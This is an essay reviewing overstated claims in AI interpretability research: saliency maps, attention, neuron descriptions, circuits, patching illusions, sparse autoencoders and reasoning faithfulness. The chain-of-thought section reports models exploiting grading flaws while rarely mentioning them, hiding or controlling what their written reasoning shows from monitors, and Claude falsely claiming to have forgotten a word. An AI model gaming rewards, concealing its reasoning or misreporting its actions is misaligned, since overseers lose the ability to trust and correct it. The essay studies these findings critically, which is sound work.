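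A saliency map colours an image according to how much each pixel supposedly contributed to a classifier's answer. For a photo of a dog, the simplest method colours each pixel by how fast the score for "dog" changes as that pixel changes. The resulting maps are noisy. In 2014 Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its maps show the dog's eyes and outline clearly. They offered it for visualising what a network had learned, but other people soon used such maps to explain single decisions.

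Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several popular methods for producing saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that explains the classifier's decisions should change once the classifier can no longer make them. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network. Someone who saw a dog's outline in such a map could easily have concluded that the classifier was basing its decision on the dog.

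Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the choice of images had confounded the test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, only the pixels near the digit carry information, so even a faithful saliency map may mark the same pixels for a trained network and a random one. On tasks they designed to avoid this problem, some of the earlier conclusions no longer held.

A method that fails the test may still be useful, and passing it doesn't establish much. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that several kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing misleading clues that users didn't already suspect, especially subtle ones such as a blurred background. People still use saliency maps widely. The safest way to use one is as a list of pixels to alter, because altering them shows whether they matter.

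### Attention weights

The attention weights in many language models seem to explain how the model works. They set how much each word contributes at a given step, and they add up to 1. Jiwei Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that attention was an important way to explain how neural models work, and many papers printed sentences with the highest-weighted words in a darker colour.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the trained network attended mostly to the word "waste". When they moved the attention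 to words that reveal nothing about the reviewer's opinion, the network still classified the review as negative.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter responded the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each review while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so no trained network had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. When they gave each set of weights to a simpler model, it performed better with the original ones. They also found that giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention on some datasets, so attention can't explain much on those datasets, whoever is right about the others.

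Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace expected that if attention explained a prediction, different attention should give a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept one good account among several. Neither position justifies the old habit of printing a highlighted sentence as evidence of why a network made its decision. Researchers who study circuits now usually treat an attention pattern as a hypothesis, which they test by changing the pattern.

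### Neuron descriptions by GPT-4

In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and each description's score measured how well the prediction matched the real activity. The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

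Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and that a description covered what a neuron responds to, not how it affects the model. The paper's title does not indicate that its claim is true of only a small share of neurons.

A description can score well and still be wrong. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to colours, when it responds only to "red" and "blue". If the test texts contain plenty of red and blue, many unrelated words and hardly any green, the wrong description will score well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether neurons with high-scoring descriptions were active on all text that fitted the description, and only on that text. They found high error rates. When they changed the neurons' activations, the descriptions had little or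 no power to predict the effect on the model.

This last test provides weaker evidence than it seems to. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position*, an audit of how interpretability papers support causal claims, that the test assumes a single neuron is the right unit to test. If the model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may do nothing even when its description is correct.

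Descriptions can still be useful as leads. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of AI, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small Llama model had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. AI-written descriptions of the most active neurons mentioned the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses. The date 9/11 does come after 9/9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. The descriptions therefore suggested a cause, which the researchers tested by suppressing those neurons. The model then gave the right answer.

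### The circuit for names, and a patching illusion

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, describes the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The full model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and the circuit's 26 heads alone reproduced about 87% of that lead.

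Wang and colleagues called their study the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end, and said that their tests also pointed to gaps in their understanding. They found one complication when they disabled the heads that copy the name, because other heads that had been mostly inactive took over.

Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores like the 87% depend heavily on details of the test, such as what researchers substitute for the activations outside the circuit, so the figure reflects the method as well as the circuit. However, Jack Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in a larger version of GPT-2, and about 78% of the heads also took part in a different task, naming the colour of an object. The circuit seems to be real, though its exact boundary and score are less certain. Two of the heads that detect repetition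 are the ones that later differed so much when researchers tried to certify them.

A more worrying problem arises with patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's activations from one input into its run on another. If the output changes to match the first input, they conclude that this part stores the relevant information. In a 2023 paper, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this conclusion can be wrong.

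A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. For an input x, the units are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x. It doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so all the information about x reaches the output through h₃. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the average of h₁ and h₂ from a run on x = 5. This average has to rise from 0.5 to 2.5. The patch spreads the change equally, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But neither unit affects the output in normal use. The patch changed the output by using information from h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

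Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in GPT-2, both in the task with names and in factual recall. A partial remedy is to remove the part of the patched direction that later layers can't read, then patch again. In the example, only h₂ would remain, and patching it would change nothing because it is zero in both runs.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed a method that searches for such directions, published a reply in January 2024. They argued that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases in GPT-2 resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They also wrote that the paper had advanced the field, and Geiger is an author of the version of it presented at the conference ICLR that year, so the two sides' views were fairly close. The arithmetic of the example is beyond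 dispute, but it is still unclear how often the problem occurs in real networks. A successful patch alone can't answer that question.

### Sparse autoencoders

Until 2024, it was uncertain whether sparse autoencoders would work on anything larger than toy models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. The paper's first key result is that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models."

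The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which 65% were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

The researchers also tested what the features do. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money. When they turned up a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest natural value, Claude wrote an email asking for $1,000,000. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. When they turned up a feature for openness and honesty, it gave an accurate answer instead.

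Templeton and colleagues wrote that their features were incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether the features captured the model's computations. They chose the features in their detailed examples because those were easy to interpret. They also warned against reading much into the existence of a feature for deception, since a model can represent lies without telling any.

Three questions about these features have since received at least partial answers:

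A high score alone doesn't show that an AI-written label for a feature reflects something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models of several sizes with models whose weights were random. In many settings, labels for the random models' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to label, and such features can arise without any training.

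An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which suggests that the autoencoders were at fault. The later title identifies the scores as the problem, which is a narrower and better supported claim. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that researchers had trained autoencoders on random weights since Anthropic's first paper on them in 2023. The commenter had also found a feature that tracks position in the text, and says that no random network would produce it. Some features can therefore reflect learning even if the average score can't show it.

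Lin and Liu report that Patrick Leask and colleagues found about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Many of the larger one's features also broke down into combinations of the smaller one's. This makes it hard to regard any one set of features as the true list of the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data whose true features were known, in which the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

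In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to improve probes with autoencoder features on 113 datasets, under conditions where the features ought to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. The features did better than simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. Ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds of request absent from the training data, while probes that used sparse autoencoder features did worse. The team said it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it still released a large new set of them for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

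Templeton and colleagues had found that features steered Claude better than simple directions built from the one or few examples used to find each feature. In most cases, those directions failed to steer Claude as intended. The results are compatible, because an autoencoder may help someone who has two examples and no clear idea what to look for, but add nothing for someone with a thousand labelled examples. However, the AI agent in the tests with planted behaviours also had no labelled examples, and autoencoders helped it little on average.

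The modest form of the 2024 claim has held up. Some features have sensible labels, and turning them up has the expected effect. But nobody has shown that a list of features faithfully describes what a large model computes.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the most direct explanation of their answers. When OpenAI introduced its first such model in September 2024, it wrote that the reasoning allows people to "read the mind" of the model, assuming the reasoning is faithful and legible. Readers can easily overlook that assumption when the reasoning is in fluent English.

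In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the grading rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

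One reply is that a hint is too simple to need any written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in July 2025 that the tasks that matter most require a model to write out its steps, and found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had also found that a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. Written reasoning can therefore be very informative when it reveals a problem, but reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that no problem exists.

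The reply assumes that models must write out steps to solve hard tasks, which is becoming less true. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the leading models can solve more and more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A study at OpenAI by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), links the ability to reason silently to better pretraining, which developers are unlikely to give up. The institute does not think anything else can fully replace reading the reasoning yet. Both studies measure how far people can rely on written reasoning, which is more useful than arguing over whether it makes the model transparent.

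### "Recent advancements … have resolved this issue"

All of these claims came from researchers, and most had caveats, but the boldest claim of the period came from investors. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about open-source AI. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It used the same sentence in written evidence to the UK Parliament.

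One of its partners, Martin Casado, repeated the claim in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). None of these statements named an advance. Casado also compared open-source AI to software that thousands of people inspect line by line for flaws, but nobody can inspect a model's billions of weights the way programmers inspect code.

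Researchers rejected the claim. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false and called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in Geneva in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

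The signatories of the letter to Biden included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. If Anyone Builds It reports that Carmack later called the claim "clearly incorrect", but said he had not proofread the letter and had little interest in the question. Casado also admitted, when pressed, that it was untrue. Lovely found it still pinned to the top of Casado's Twitter page months later, and neither Casado nor the firm responded to a request for comment. According to If Anyone Builds It, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

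*EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (Casper, 2024) argues that Anthropic's way of presenting its work seems to have led to overstated claims about interpretability. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, praised the experiments in Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet but objected to general statements such as the one about interpretable features for large models. Of the ten predictions he had published about the paper, he judged that it fulfilled the first three and none of the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods can. He began to suspect that the research served Anthropic's reputation for safety more than safety itself.

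Commenters replied that Andreessen Horowitz was at fault, because Anthropic's researchers had always said that much remained to be done and had never written anything close to "resolved". Casper called these points basically fair but still thought that unqualified headlines help create such misconceptions.

The letter came six months before the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, so only earlier work, such as Anthropic's October 2023 paper on a single-layer transformer, could have influenced it. Nobody has shown that the letter's writers had read even that paper. Casper's general point is plausible, since "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features" is true only if it means some features rather than a full account, and a hurried reader may not ask which is meant. But this does not excuse people who, without checking with anyone who worked on the problem, told two governments that it was solved.

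Critics of interpretability claims can exaggerate too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that researchers understand AI less than one-thousandth as well as the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue understood their program. The book admits that this figure was not calculated but stands "by it anyway".

### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu looked for a wider pattern by checking whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. In the patching example, a researcher who infers from a successful patch that a direction stores x is making one such assumption, that the patch doesn't open a route the model doesn't normally use. The effect of the patch can't confirm this assumption, because the effect would be just as large if the assumption were false.

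For the main audit, one person rated ten papers on circuits, autoencoders and related methods. Several of the papers described above were among them.

- None had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all.
- None contained what the audit counts as a test that could have refuted the causal claim, though three checked how sensitive their results were.
- Five treated a good score on some measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as sufficient support for the causal claim. Three did so with caveats. The two that kept the questions apart were both critiques of existing methods, and one was the paper on patching illusions.

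Two other people then rated 30 papers. Again, none had a section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the raters. All six papers on autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on patching did. Lin and Liu think people who work on patching have become more careful because of the literature on illusions.

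The larger audit is much weaker than it appears, because the raters saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 papers had one was almost guaranteed. The raters also agreed only modestly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

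The smaller audit used the main texts, but its ten papers were chosen deliberately, and it contains at least one mistake, describing Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer transformer as a study of GPT-2. Its criticism of Wang and colleagues is also harsh, given that they discovered the backup heads in their own circuit. Lin and Liu accept that neither sample shows how common the problem is. They recommend that a paper making a causal claim list its assumptions and state which result would count against the claim, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the counts.

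### Four kinds of error

Most of these cases come down to a few mistakes, and some involve more than one.

| Error | Cases | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Guided backpropagation; scores for feature labels | The same analysis on a random network |
| A proxy taken for the claim | Attention weights; GPT-4's neuron scores; successful patches; written reasoning | An intervention, plus a search for other ways to get the same result |
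| One case generalised | A few well-chosen features taken to represent millions | A random sample of features, inputs and models |
| Caveats lost in retelling | "Resolved" | Asking the researchers before repeating the claim |

Mistaking a proxy for the claim is the hardest of these errors to avoid, since nobody can measure "understanding" directly and every study needs a stand-in. Researchers often decide whether two networks have learned the same features by checking whether the directions in their autoencoders line up. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that 98% of the directions matched across small language models trained from different starting points. Yet an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than guessing their average would have. A single rotation of the activations almost completely fixed this. The models may well have had the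 same features in different coordinates, but the 98% match could not show that an autoencoder trained on one would work on the other. McCann is one independent researcher and the largest models had 70 million parameters, so the result needs replication.

Losing the caveats differs from the other errors because better experiments can't prevent it. Researchers can make it less likely by putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the result. "GPT-4 wrote good descriptions for about one neuron in 300" is harder to misquote than "Language models can explain neurons".

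### Corrections from within the field

Defenders of interpretability research can point out that researchers in the field made nearly all of these corrections themselves. Nanda co-wrote both the paper on patching illusions and the study of 113 datasets. Anthropic's researchers tested their company's model and published the 25% figure. DeepMind's team announced that a method it had invested in heavily was doing worse than a simple one. A young science ought to correct itself this way, and the field's conduct compares well with that of the firm that let its false statement to two governments stand.

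The defence has limits. Four years passed between guided backpropagation and the test that revealed its flaws, and people used its maps in good faith in the meantime. For GPT-4's neuron descriptions the gap was about four months, which suggests that the field has become quicker to check itself. A correction also helps only those who hear about it. And when the same few groups propose the methods, design the tests and write the critiques, they may share unquestioned assumptions, which independent replication is meant to catch.

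These cases are well known because somebody found a fault in them, so they don't show how common overstatement is. Counting them could overestimate or underestimate the rate. Critics prefer famous targets, and a result that holds up, like the circuit that continues repeated sequences, attracts less attention than a refutation. But most interpretability papers have probably never faced a serious attempt to refute them, so some overstated claims must remain unrefuted.

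To estimate how often interpretability papers overstate their claims, someone would have to draw papers at random, record each paper's main claim before testing it, and pay independent teams to run the tests. Even a fairly large project, testing 30 claims, would give only a rough estimate. If six of them failed, the true share of overstated claims could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%.
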